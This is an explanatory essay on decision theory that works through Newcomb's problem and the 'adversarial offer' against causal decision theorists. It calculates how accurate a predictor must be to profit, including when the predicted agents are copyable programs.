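# Predicting Artificial Agents in Order to Exploit Them: How Good the Predictor Must Be, and What Inspectable Code Changes

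## What does it mean to exploit an agent by predicting it?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what each option will lead to. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a company, or a computer program. The usual advice is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and take the option with the highest total. Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use. The disagreement matters most when a predictor has already forecast what the agent will do and acted on the forecast. Such a predictor can sometimes design an offer that looks good to the agent but loses it money on average.

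### Newcomb's problem and two decision theories

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Earlier, a predictor studied the agent and put the million in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to take that box alone. Her predictions are reliable, and *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets their accuracy at 99 percent. By the time the agent chooses, she has filled the boxes and left, and the agent knows all of this.

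Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an act by the outcome to be expected given that the agent chooses it, so it treats the choice as evidence about what the predictor did. An agent that takes only the opaque box can be 99 percent confident that the predictor foresaw this and filled it, so it expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. An agent that takes both boxes expects 0.01 × $1,000,000 plus the visible $1,000, or $11,000. Under EDT, the agent should therefore take only the opaque box.

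The other way starts from the fact that the million is already in the opaque box or already absent. If the agent gives probability p to its being there, taking only the opaque box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is. Causal decision theory (CDT) values an act by what it would bring about, with beliefs about earlier predictions held fixed, so under CDT the agent should take both, regardless of the predictor's 99 percent record.

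Philosophers remain split on Newcomb's problem. In the 2020 survey tabulated in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, about 39 percent of the 1,071 respondents to the question accepted or leaned toward taking two boxes, 31 percent accepted or leaned toward taking one, and 31 percent gave some other answer.

The causal side has a reasonable argument. Suppose a lesion in the arteries both makes people love smoking and gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. A person who enjoys smoking and doesn't know whether she has the lesion gains nothing by abstaining, since abstaining can't change whether she has it. The standard version of EDT tells her to abstain anyway, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Most people find that advice silly, and causal decision theorists think one-boxing is the same mistake.

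In Newcomb's problem, the causal reasoner ends up with less money than the evidential one, but he still gains $1,000 at the predictor's expense. She couldn't make a profit by charging admission, because a causal reasoner who expects the opaque box to be empty won't pay more than $1,000 to play. His defenders can therefore say that the predictor is rewarding irrationality. To show that he is exploitable, a critic needs a case where he could decline an offer and keep his money, but accepts and loses money to the person who made it. Such a case would also give someone a motive to seek out causal reasoners, which Newcomb's predictor lacks.

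### The adversarial offer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents an "adversarial offer" in which a seller puts two boxes on sale at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy.

| The seller predicted that he would | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
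| buy box 1 | empty | $3 |
| buy box 2 | $3 | empty |
| buy neither | $3 | $3 |

The buyer and seller both believe that the seller's prediction has an accuracy of 0.75. Accuracy, written α, is the probability that, if the buyer takes a box, it is the one the seller expected him to take, and so is empty. The buyer has no coin or other random device whose result the seller cannot predict.

A causal reasoner cannot change what the seller did yesterday, so he asks how likely each box is to hold money, going by what he believed before he made up his mind. Let p₁ be the probability he gives to her having predicted that he would buy box 1, p₂ the same for box 2, and p₀ the probability that she predicted he would buy neither. The three add up to 1. Reading down the table, box 1 holds money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. The sum of those two is

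(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀,

which is at least 1. Two numbers that add up to at least 1 cannot both be less than one half. So, whatever the buyer believes about the seller, he must think that at least one of the boxes has an even chance or better of holding $3. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him and costs $1. He expects to come out at least $0.50 ahead, and he buys.

His exact beliefs affect only which box he picks. If he is sure that the seller expected him to buy a box but has no idea which one, he expects to gain $0.50 from either. If he thinks there is an 80 percent chance that she expected him to buy box 1 and a 20 percent chance that she expected him to buy box 2, he expects to lose $0.40 on box 1 and gain $1.40 on box 2, so he buys box 2.

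The seller collects $1 on every sale. She predicts wrongly one time in four, and the buyer then finds $3, so she pays out $0.75 per sale on average and keeps $0.25, which is the buyer's average loss. A somewhat less accurate seller would still profit, and a perfect one would keep the whole dollar. The causal reasoner would buy even from the perfect seller, because he doesn't consider her accuracy when he calculates his expected gain.

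A buyer who follows CDT, as its proponents usually formulate it, will pay $1 for a box even if he has heard the 0.75 figure and can work out that a box he buys contains $0.75 on average. Oesterheld explained why in the online exchange *How does this allow extracting money from CDTheorists?*, answering a reader who thought such a buyer would keep his dollar. The $0.75 is the average *given that* the buyer takes the box, which is the quantity an evidential reasoner uses. CDT uses the buyer's estimate of the contents without that condition, and for at least one box this estimate is $1.50 or more. After paying, the buyer learns what he chose, updates on it, and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty and worth $0.75 on average. He would then gladly sell it back for 90 cents.

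An evidential reasoner makes the update before paying. He values buying either box at 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 and declining at $0, so he declines. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, other theories that recommend one box in Newcomb's problem give the same advice here. One is Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory. An agent that follows it asks which output of its own decision procedure would have the best results, and treats an accurate predictor's model of it as a second instance of that procedure. When it imagines buying box 1, it therefore also imagines that the seller most likely predicted this and left box 1 empty. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with EDT about the smoking lesion, where nothing is modelling the smoker, and recommend smoking.

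Oesterheld and Conitzer also extend the offer so that the causal reasoner is certain to lose money. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday for a sale on Tuesday, and on Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday if he gets the chance, and on Monday he expects that purchase to lose $0.25 on average, as he would if someone else were buying. He therefore pays the $0.20, though he could have kept all his money by refusing on both days. The example assumes that he cannot bind himself on Monday to refuse on Tuesday, which is true of most people most of the time.

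Some causal decision theorists deny that their theory ever recommends buying. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Wolfgang Schwarz objects that the buyer in the argument judges the boxes by the beliefs he held before he started deliberating. In Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, an option has to look best at the moment of choice, and no option in the adversarial offer does. A buyer about to take box 1 has reason to think that the seller foresaw it, which makes box 2 look better, and a buyer about to decline has reason to think that both boxes are full. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided, and that he will make money on average if the seller cannot foresee how the indecision ends.

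In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) also defends CDT and reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He shows that, in a related problem, a causal reasoner who keeps changing his mind until time runs out is in effect choosing at random. He suggests, but does not claim to prove, that the adversarial offer may be impossible to set up for the same reason. Both replies assume that the seller cannot predict where the wavering will stop. That is reasonable for a person in front of two boxes, but much less safe for a program, whose wavering is itself a computation that someone else may be able to repeat. Neither reply successfully defends orthodox CDT, the version Oesterheld and Conitzer were criticizing.

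### Informed and uninformed victims

Oesterheld and Conitzer stress that the buyer in the adversarial offer knows all the rules, including how the seller fills the boxes and how often she is right. A buyer who reasons causally would still buy even if an outside predictor filled the boxes and gave them to the seller closed, so that she knew no more about their contents than he did. His losses therefore come from how he uses what he knows.

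Far more often, a forecaster wins because the other party doesn't realize how predictable it is. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example, since most people's throws follow patterns that programs can learn. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention one online bot that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and had won 61 percent more often than it had lost, or about 62 of every 100 rounds that weren't ties.

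Suppose the owner of such a bot offers a passer-by a single round, paying him $1.20 if he wins, taking $1 if he loses, and exchanging nothing on a tie. The passer-by thinks his throws are unpredictable, so he expects to win as often as he loses and to gain an average of 10 cents per round that isn't a tie. If he is as predictable as the bot's usual opponents, he instead loses an average of about 16 cents. Causal and evidential decision theory give the same expected value to someone who believes his choice carries no information about the forecast, so he should play under either theory. Any predictable player who believes he is unpredictable can lose money this way, whatever decision theory he follows.

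Now suppose he sees the bot's record before he plays. If he is an evidential reasoner, he concludes that he will probably lose whichever throw he picks, and he declines to play. If he is an orthodox causal reasoner, he notes that the bot has already settled on its throw. Whatever that throw is, one of his three options wins $1.20, one loses $1.00 and one ties, so his three possible payoffs add up to $0.20. However he spreads his probabilities over the bot's throw, at least one option must therefore have an expected payoff of at least a third of that, nearly 7 cents, so he accepts. The reasoning is the same as with the boxes, where at least one purchase had to look good.

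The right remedy for a victim depends on whether he was uninformed or was following CDT. An uninformed victim needs the facts, which he could get from a seller's record or a few rounds against the bot for no money. A victim who follows CDT already has the facts, so a remedy would have to change how he reasons or how predictable he is. An observer can't tell the two apart from a string of losses alone, because an agent that keeps losing to a good forecaster may be following CDT or may never have worked out that anyone was forecasting it. The losses are evidence that it follows CDT only if it demonstrably understood the terms.

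### Three ways to predict

A statistical predictor sorts the agent into a category and forecasts that it will do what members of that category have mostly done. Neal's predictor, for example, might use a person's age, grades and place of birth. Inspection means reading the agent's code, its weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training) or its internal states to work out what it will do. Simulation means running a copy of the agent on the same or a similar input and seeing what it does. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) models simulation as an extra move that a player can make before choosing her own, in exchange for part of her payoff.

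Statistics work on both people and programs, but inspection and simulation hardly work on people at all, since nobody can read a person's next decision from the wiring of their brain or run a second copy of them. Oesterheld and Conitzer allow that an atom-by-atom copy of someone who chooses deterministically would in principle reveal the choice, though current technology cannot make one. Copying and running a program, however, is routine. If the buyer is a deterministic program (one that always gives the same output for the same input) and the seller has its source code, she can run it on her own offer, see which box it buys, and leave that box empty.

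Software is also easier to experiment on. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) observe in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* that its owner can run many copies, erase their memories or examine the code. A seller who can do the same may try an offer on a copy, erase its memory and try a different price. The same paper suggests treating a large language model as a program whose output depends on its architecture, its weights, the prompt and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that copying is normal for software and that different people may use copies or near-copies of one agent to act for them. The seller may therefore not have to steal anything, since she could subscribe to the same product as her customer and rehearse the sale on her own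 account. She would still lack any private instructions the customer had given his copy, so her forecast would be limited by how well she guessed them.

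## How accurate must the predictor be?

A seller who has to guess at her customer's private instructions will sometimes forecast wrongly. How many mistakes she can afford depends on the price of a box, c, and the prize, v. She receives c on every sale. With probability α the buyer has taken the box she expected and finds nothing, and with probability 1 − α he finds the prize, so a sale earns her on average

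c − v(1 − α).

This is above zero when α is greater than 1 − c/v, the break-even accuracy. With $1 boxes and $3 prizes, the break-even accuracy is two thirds. The seller in the original offer has an accuracy of 0.75, which is above that threshold. A seller with an accuracy of 0.6 pays out an average of 0.4 × $3 = $1.20 for each $1 box she sells, so she loses an average of $0.20 per sale.

An evidential reasoner would buy from the second seller. If he knows her accuracy α, he values a box at v(1 − α) − c, which is her average loss per sale, so he buys only when she loses money on average. A seller with a public and correct record can therefore profit only from people who don't use that record to value the box they are about to take, such as orthodox causal reasoners.

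### How small an edge is enough

The seller doesn't have to offer $3. A causal reasoner thinks at least one of the two boxes has an even chance or better of holding the prize, so that box is worth at least half the prize to him. He is therefore certain to buy if the prize is more than twice the price. With a smaller prize, whether he buys depends on his beliefs. The buyer who was 80 percent sure that the seller had predicted box 1 would pay $1 for box 2 if the prize were over $1.25. A seller who doesn't know the buyer's beliefs must offer more than $2 to be sure of selling a box for $1.

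If v is just above 2c, the break-even accuracy is just above 1/2. Oesterheld and Conitzer use this to answer causal decision theorists who say that nobody could predict them well enough. A seller who chose at random which box to leave empty would be right half the time. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she makes money with any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). With an accuracy of 0.6, that range is $2 to $2.50, so the seller who was losing 20 cents a sale would make 16 cents if she cut the prize to $2.10. They conclude that an agent who follows CDT has to be completely unpredictable to be safe from such offers.

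As the prize falls toward 2c, her average profit rises toward c − 2c(1 − α) = c(2α − 1), so she can earn at most 2α − 1 per dollar of price.

| Accuracy | Profit per $1 sale with a $3 prize | Largest prize that doesn't lose money | Best profit per $1 sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | −$0.47 | $2.04 | $0.02 |
| 0.55 | −$0.35 | $2.22 | $0.10 |
| 0.75 | $0.25 | $4.00 | $0.50 |
| 1 | $1.00 | no limit | $1.00 |

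In practice, the seller may have to offer more than the minimum prize. With a prize of $2.10, the buyer may expect to gain only 5 cents, and a person might not bother for that. If he won't act unless he expects to gain at least m, she needs a prize of 2(c + m) to be sure he will buy, and her break-even accuracy becomes 1 − c/(2(c + m)). For a $1 box, that is about 0.545 if he requires 10 cents, and two thirds again if he requires 50 cents.

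The same arithmetic applies to the rock-paper-scissors bot. A causal reasoner will accept a round if he stands to win more than the $1 he stands to lose. Since the bot wins 1.61 rounds for each one it loses, the owner makes money as long as she pays less than $1.61 for each of his wins. Cutting the prize from $1.20 to $1.01 would raise her average profit from 16 cents to 23 cents per round that isn't a tie. The bot's usual opponents may be more careless than someone playing for money, so these figures are probably slightly too favorable to her.

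### More than two boxes

If the seller can offer many boxes, she can profit from predictions that are usually wrong. Suppose there are n boxes, the buyer may take one or none, and the seller puts a prize in every box except the one she expects him to take. If he assigns probability pᵢ to her having predicted box i, then by his estimate that box holds a prize with probability 1 − pᵢ. The pᵢ add up to at most 1, so the n values of 1 − pᵢ add up to at least n − 1, and at least one of them must be (n − 1)/n or more. He is therefore certain to buy if v × (n − 1)/n is greater than c, that is, if v/c is greater than n/(n − 1).

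With the prize just above that level, the break-even accuracy 1 − c/v falls to 1/n, the accuracy she would get by guessing a box at random. Her best profit per dollar of price is (nα − 1)/(n − 1), which for two boxes is again 2α − 1.

With ten boxes at $1 each, the prize has to be a little over $1.11. A seller who predicts the right box three times in ten can earn up to (10 × 0.3 − 1)/9, or about $0.22 a sale. Her customer wins seven times in ten but gains only about 11 cents each time, and he loses a dollar the other three times. She can earn more than a seller with two boxes and an accuracy of 0.55, who can make at most 10 cents a sale.

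For a fixed α, the best profit keeps rising as she adds boxes, and approaches α. But her accuracy would fall as she added boxes, since it is harder to predict one choice out of ten than one out of two. She should choose the number of boxes that gives the most profit given her accuracy at that number, which need not be two. Adding boxes also requires more cash on hand. Filling nine boxes ties up about $10 for a $1 sale, though she gets back the money in the boxes he doesn't take.

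### What forecasting costs

So far, the seller's forecasts have been free. If each one costs her k, her best profit on a two-box sale is c(2α − 1) − k, and she needs

α > 1/2 + k/(2c).

On a $1 box, a one-cent forecast raises the required accuracy to 0.505, a 10-cent forecast raises it to 0.55, and a 50-cent forecast raises it to 0.75. If the forecast costs as much as the box, even a perfect predictor makes nothing. On a $100 box, a 50-cent forecast raises the required accuracy to only 0.5025.

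This assumes that everyone she makes a forecast about goes on to buy. If only one person in ten does, because the rest reason evidentially or ignore her, each sale has to cover the cost of ten one-cent forecasts, and she needs an accuracy of 0.55 instead of 0.505. She would make more money by finding out which customers are causal reasoners before she spends anything on predicting which box they will take.

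She may also have to pay a fixed cost F to collect data or build a model. Spread over N sales, this adds F/N to the cost of each, so the condition becomes α > 1/2 + (k + F/N)/(2c). If her accuracy is 0.55, each forecast costs one cent and F is $10,000, she earns at most 9 cents per sale on a $1 box before the fixed cost, and needs about 111,000 sales to break even. On a $100 box, she earns almost $10 per sale and needs about 1,000 sales.

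High prices therefore suit the seller, but only up to a point. The buyer in Oesterheld and Conitzer's offer is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about how much he expects to win on average. Most people care about risk when the stakes are large. Suppose a buyer has $1,000 in all and values money logarithmically, so that every doubling of his wealth is worth the same to him. To be sure that he will pay $100 for a box, the seller has to offer a prize of about $211 instead of $200. That raises her break-even accuracy from 0.5 to about 0.526. If her accuracy is 0.55, it cuts her best profit from $10 to $5. On a $1 box, the buyer's risk aversion makes almost no difference.

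### Which accuracy counts

The α in these formulas is the seller's accuracy *among people who buy*, which can differ greatly from her overall accuracy. Suppose she makes an offer to 1,000 people, of whom 900 will decline and 100 will buy. If she predicts that everyone will decline, she is right 90 percent of the time, but she fills both boxes for every customer, so her α is zero and she pays out the full prize on all 100 sales. Another seller always predicts that the person will buy one box or the other. She is wrong about all 900 who decline, but this costs her nothing beyond the forecasts, since people who decline win no prize. If she picks the right box for 60 of the 100 buyers, she is right only 6 percent of the time overall, but her α is 0.6 and, with $2.10 prizes, she makes $16.

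A seller should therefore never act on a prediction that the buyer will take nothing. Even if she thinks he will probably decline, she should leave empty the box she thinks he would take if he bought. She loses nothing by this if he declines, and it may save her the prize if he buys. A causal reasoner who knows that she does this will still buy, because one box is still sure to be full. In the original offer, with an accuracy of 0.75 and $3 prizes, suppose that half of her mistakes came from expecting no purchase. If she left one box empty at random in those cases, she would be right in half of them, which would raise her accuracy to about 0.81 and her profit from $0.25 to almost $0.44 a sale.

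The predictor may also be better at foreseeing one choice than the other. Neal gives an example for Newcomb's problem in which 85 percent of people take both boxes. His predictor sorts people into two groups and guesses that each person will do what most of their group does. She correctly predicts 89 percent of the two-boxers but only 73 percent of the one-boxers. She can make the two figures equal by sometimes guessing the less likely choice, but her overall accuracy then falls from 87 percent to at most 77.

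A box seller's profit depends on her average accuracy over all sales, so she can make money with uneven accuracy as long as nobody takes advantage of it. Suppose her accuracy is 0.9 on people who take box 1 and 0.4 on people who take box 2, with equal numbers of each. With $2.10 prizes, she makes an average of 79 cents on each sale of box 1 and loses an average of 26 cents on each sale of box 2, for an overall profit of 26.5 cents per sale. If her record for each box becomes public, though, evidential reasoners will buy box 2, which is worth $1.26 to them.

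She can fix this by changing the prizes. If she puts $5 in box 1 and $1.26 in box 2, a causal reasoner will want box 1 if he thinks it has more than a 20 percent chance of being full, and box 2 if he gives it more than about 79 percent. The two chances add up to at least 100 percent and the two thresholds to slightly less, so at least one box will look worth buying. She now makes an average of 50 cents on box 1 and about 24 cents on box 2, and evidential reasoners stay away from both. She can always find such a pair of prizes if her accuracies on the two boxes add up to more than 100 percent, though new prizes will change which box people pick, and perhaps how predictable they are.

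"She is right 90 percent of the time" can also mean two different things: that 90 percent of the people who make a given choice had been predicted to make it, or that 90 percent of the people predicted to make a choice go on to make it. The philosopher Isaac Levi raised this point about Newcomb's problem in 1975, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) mention in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. The second meaning doesn't imply the first. For example, suppose a seller makes 1,000 sales, having predicted box 1 in 990 of them and box 2 in the other 10, and nine tenths of each group do as she predicted. Then 108 people buy box 2, and 99 of them, about 92 percent, find the prize, even though her advertised 90 percent is true of her predictions for each box.

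Customers may also know things about themselves that the seller doesn't. Neal notes that someone who hears of a predictor with 90 percent accuracy might think some unusual trait puts him among the 10 percent it gets wrong, which is harder to believe at 99.99 percent. Some people who think this will be right. Suppose a seller's accuracy is 0.5 on a fifth of the population and about 0.81 on everyone else, for an overall accuracy of 0.75. If only the unpredictable fifth come to buy, she loses an average of 50 cents on each $3 sale. She doesn't have this problem with causal reasoners, because the predictable ones buy too.

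### Sellers who overrate themselves

If a seller overestimates her accuracy, her profit per sale falls short of what she expected by the prize times the error in her estimate. A seller who believes her accuracy is 0.75 when it is really 0.6 expects to make $250 from 1,000 sales with $3 prizes, but loses $200. With $2.10 prizes, she expects $475 and still makes $160. A small prize therefore limits the harm from overconfidence, and it is also the most profitable choice for a given accuracy. But she still loses on average if her accuracy is only one half, because she has to offer a prize of more than 2c to be sure of selling to a causal reasoner. A buyer can hold her to that accuracy by choosing with a coin flip she can't predict.

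The seller may need many sales to find out how well she predicts. Someone guessing at random will be right at least 55 percent of the time in about one in 40 runs of 400 sales, so a seller who scores 55 percent over 400 sales has fairly good evidence of an edge. Equally good evidence of a one-percentage-point edge takes about 10,000 sales. Luck also has a large effect on her takings. With an accuracy of 0.51 and a prize of $2.02, she expects to make about $100 from 10,000 sales at $1 each, but she has about a one in six chance of losing money.

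The buyer's opinion of the seller's accuracy matters in the two-day version of the offer, where he pays $0.20 on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale only because he expects to lose more than that by buying. If he overestimates her accuracy, she can collect the fee even if she is only guessing, since a customer who pays to cancel never opens a box. With $3 prizes, the fee is worth more to her than the expected profit from the sale whenever her true accuracy is below about 0.73. But if she is only guessing and he buys a box on Tuesday instead of paying to cancel, she loses $0.50 on average.

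### The threshold in Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem there is a similar threshold, but it marks the accuracy at which EDT changes its advice, since the predictor has nothing to sell. An evidential reasoner who takes only the opaque box expects α × $1,000,000. If he takes both, he expects $1,000 + (1 − α) × $1,000,000. The first is larger when

α > 1/2 + 1,000/(2 × 1,000,000) = 0.5005.

Below that threshold, EDT and CDT both recommend taking two boxes. The formula resembles the seller's condition with forecasting costs, because in both cases 2α − 1 times a large sum must exceed a small fixed sum. Neal points out that the threshold would be 0.55 if the visible box held a tenth of the opaque box's prize instead of a thousandth.

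Martin Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* consisted largely of Nozick's comments on readers' letters about the puzzle. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve it, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Many of the one-boxers had worked out the .5005 threshold themselves and saw no further difficulty. Nozick pointed out that this threshold assumes a person values each extra dollar equally. For someone who values a million dollars only ten times as much as a thousand, and who places no value on another thousand on top of a million, the threshold would be about .526.

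In a letter printed in Gardner, the economist William Bamberger objected that the calculation compares the average winnings of people who take one box with those of people who take two, rather than the two amounts that one person could get. Causal decision theorists would agree, and the objection is serious in Newcomb's problem. It doesn't help the buyer much in the adversarial offer, because the seller's income is an average over the people who buy.

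Nozick thought the problem needed a nearly certain predictor. In his 1969 paper he presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 percent of the time. But at that accuracy an evidential reasoner still expects more from one box ($600,000) than from two ($401,000). Neal, a two-boxer like Nozick, disagrees with him about how people would behave and thinks many would take one box at 60 percent. He points out that philosophers often discuss a predictor who is right 90 or 95 percent of the time, though their arguments for one-boxing would apply just as well at 51 percent.

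Neal describes a 1992 study in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 people a version of Newcomb's problem with about a dollar at stake. They told participants that a computer program, which did not actually exist, had correctly predicted 92 percent of the people who took one box and 83 percent of those who took both. Sixty-five percent of the participants took one box. This suggests that most people will take one box without being nearly certain that the predictor is right, at least when the stakes are tiny and they don't think about it for long. The study doesn't show what they would do if the predictor were 60 percent accurate.

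If Nozick was right about people, a mediocre predictor could make money from customers whom an excellent one couldn't exploit. Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor is almost certain to be right, but both when she is right 60 percent of the time, gives weight to a forecast only if it is very accurate. If he reasons the same way about the adversarial offer, he will refuse to buy from a seller who is right 99 percent of the time but will buy from one who is right 60 percent of the time, and with $2.10 prizes he will lose an average of 16 cents a box.

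## Can a predictor be that accurate without running the agent?

A seller can sometimes reach an accuracy of 60 percent using only records of what people usually do. If 60 percent of buyers take the box on the left, she can reach that accuracy by always leaving that box empty, even though she knows nothing about the individual customer. If different kinds of people have different habits, she can do better by working out which kind each customer is.

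### Sorting people into categories

Neal describes such a method for Newcomb's problem. The predictor chooses attributes she can observe, such as whether someone was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall, or has a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimeters. Four yes-or-no attributes make 16 categories. She finds out what share of the people in each category take one box, then predicts that each new person will choose as most people in their category did. The attributes don't have to cause the choice. Height probably has little effect on how people reason about the problem, but shorter people are more likely to be women, who may choose differently from men.

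Neal has no data on how well this would work. He argues that almost every trait differs on average between groups, including how much people like popcorn and how well they play backgammon, so it would be a strange coincidence if choices in Newcomb's problem didn't differ too.

Collecting the data is harder. People may not do what they say they would do, so the predictor has to watch people who believe they are facing a real predictor with a stated accuracy. She does not have that accuracy at that point, so she has to deceive them, perhaps by bribing others to pose as past participants. If she claims to be right 70 percent of the time but can predict only 65 percent of their choices, she starts again with a lower figure, until the accuracy she claims matches the accuracy she can achieve. Neal thinks she would probably find such a figure, but accepts that only an experiment could settle it.

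The seller of boxes has an easier job, because causal reasoners will buy from her however accurate her predictions are. She can start by choosing the empty box at random and offering $2.10 prizes, which loses her an average of 5 cents on each $1 sale. She could collect a thousand records of real choices this way for about $50, without lying to anyone.

More attributes give finer categories but leave fewer people in each. With 20 attributes there are more than a million categories, and she would need to observe hundreds of millions of people to fill them. Neal suggests a statistical model in which attributes interact only in pairs, which has 231 numbers to estimate. She could then group people by the model's estimate of how likely they are to take one box, and count how people in a fresh sample choose in each group. These counts would be sound even if the model were badly wrong.

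Shafir and Tversky came closest to testing this. They told participants about a prediction program that didn't exist, and afterwards looked for a rule that would have predicted the participants' choices. Neal reports that a simple rule based on each person's answers to earlier questions would have identified 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers. Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on, so it would probably do worse on new people.

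### When people know their own category

According to Neal, a Newcomb problem is genuine only if nothing the participant knows should change how likely he thinks it is that the predictor foresaw his choice. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, he should be 99 percent confident that she foresaw whatever he does, even after considering everything he knows about himself.

He illustrates how this can fail with a story by three philosophers, Viger, Hefer and Viger. A game-show oracle named Cassandra is right 99 percent of the time. One contestant is a philosophy graduate student, and Cassandra's only question to her was whether she was one. The student reasons that the money is already in the box or it isn't, takes both boxes, and goes home with $1,000. Neal points out that she could have worked out beforehand that the opaque box was empty, though the story seems meant to make her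 look foolish. Her classmates had just scoffed at another contestant for taking one box, so she knew how philosophy students choose, and she knew that Cassandra had nothing else to go on. Taking only the opaque box would have left her with nothing. Since she would learn nothing new about the contents from her choice, EDT also recommends taking both.

Neal then tries to repair the story by supposing that the student has just arrived from a career in military intelligence and hasn't heard what her classmates think. She can then treat her own choice as evidence of theirs, and so of Cassandra's prediction. But she might also think her background makes her unlike them. Cassandra could be right about 99 percent of philosophy students and still predict former intelligence officers very badly.

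A participant who doesn't know his category has no such problem and should trust the advertised accuracy, so the predictor can avoid the problem by keeping her categories secret. Even if he does know his category, the effect may be small. In one of Neal's examples, the predictor uses two categories and is right 70 percent of the time, and the participant starts with no idea how people in either category choose. He should put her chance of being right about him at 63 percent if his category contains a fifth of the population, and at 72 percent if he belongs to the other.

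The seller of boxes can safely tell causal reasoners how accurate she is, but she must keep her method secret. Suppose she has two equally large groups of customers. In one, 70 percent of buyers take box 1, and in the other, 60 percent take box 2. If she predicts that each buyer will take their group's more popular box, she is right 65 percent of the time and makes about 26 cents a sale with $2.10 prizes. If her customers find out which group they are in and how she uses it, they will all buy the box she has filled, and she will lose $1.10 on every sale.

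### How predictable are people?

The rock-paper-scissors bot that Oesterheld and Conitzer cite earned its winning record against website visitors, some of whom may not have been trying hard. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, ran a controlled experiment in which 52 students at Zhejiang University each played 300 rounds for money, knowing their opponent was a program.

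The program combined several simple models. One predicted a student's next throw from his last throw, another from his last two, and so on, up to the last five or ten. In each round, it used whichever model had done best in recent rounds. It beat more than 95 percent of the students. The five-model version won an average of about 37 more rounds than it lost. If a third of the rounds were ties, it won about 119 rounds and lost 81, or 59 of every 100 that weren't ties. This cost the average student about 5.6 of the 50 yuan that an unpredictable player could expect to earn. One student won only 47 rounds and lost 198.

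If people chose among three boxes as predictably as these students chose their throws, a seller could predict their choices with an accuracy of about 0.4, compared with 0.33 by guessing. She could then earn up to 9 cents per dollar of price.

*Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Human Decision Making* (2025) describes "win-stay, lose-shift", a commonly reported habit of repeating a throw that won and changing one that lost. But habits vary a good deal, and Wang and colleagues found that no single model worked best against everyone. This may explain why, as *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* reports, people playing simple competitive games behaved much like random players at the group level, apart from modest preferences for particular items. The Zhejiang students had such a preference, throwing rock an average of 107 times in 300 rounds, against 96 for paper and 97 for scissors. A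 seller who knew only that would have an accuracy of about 0.355 with three boxes, worth at most 3 cents per dollar. Most of her advantage would have to come from the customer's own past choices.

Results from pooled data look even less promising for the seller, but they are consistent with an edge of several percentage points, which is all she needs. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) examines more than 60,000 strings of five throws. Giving each throw an equal chance produced an error score of 0.8165, and a table of what usually followed each sequence reduced it only to 0.8120. Scores of this kind change little even when the forecaster has a useful edge. If a player throws rock 40 percent of the time and paper and scissors 30 percent each, a forecaster who knows this will still have an error of about 0.81.

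In some brain-scanning experiments, people choose between two options, as in the box sale. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, a review, describes how researchers predicted simple movement choices with 55 to 60 percent accuracy, up to seven seconds before people reported having decided. In a similar study, researchers predicted with 60 percent accuracy, up to four seconds ahead, whether people would add or subtract two numbers. Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?*, suggest that the software may have been detecting how people's choices depended on their earlier ones. The scanning group replied in Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014), *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*. As the title indicates, they argue that the signals match the coming choice better than the last one.

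The dispute matters for research on free will, but a seller would benefit if the critics were right, because records of earlier choices are much cheaper than brain scans. With an accuracy of 0.6, she can earn at most 20 percent of the price of a box, so a $100 scan would pay for itself only on boxes costing more than $500. She would also have only a few seconds to fill the boxes.

### The buyer who notices which way he is leaning

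A careful causal reasoner might notice that he is about to buy box 1, realize that the seller probably foresaw this, and buy box 2 instead. To see how this works, suppose he is sure that he will buy one of the boxes, and let q be the probability he gives to ending up with box 1. If he trusts the seller's accuracy α, the probability that she predicted box 1 is

αq + (1 − α)(1 − q).

In the original offer, α is 0.75 and the prize is $3. If he is 90 percent sure that he will take box 1, he thinks there is a 70 percent chance that she predicted it, so he expects to lose 10 cents on box 1 and gain $1.10 on box 2. If he becomes 90 percent sure of box 2 instead, the figures are reversed. The boxes look equally good only when q is one half, and he then expects to gain 50 cents from either.

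Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that every option in their offer is open to such second thoughts. The seller needs to predict the buyer's final choice. Suppose he always switches once. A seller who predicted his first leaning with 0.75 accuracy would be right about his purchase only a quarter of the time, and would lose $1.25 a sale on average. She would soon notice, reverse her predictions, and be right three quarters of the time again. If she works from sales records, she won't need to reverse her predictions, because the records show what people bought after all their changes of mind.

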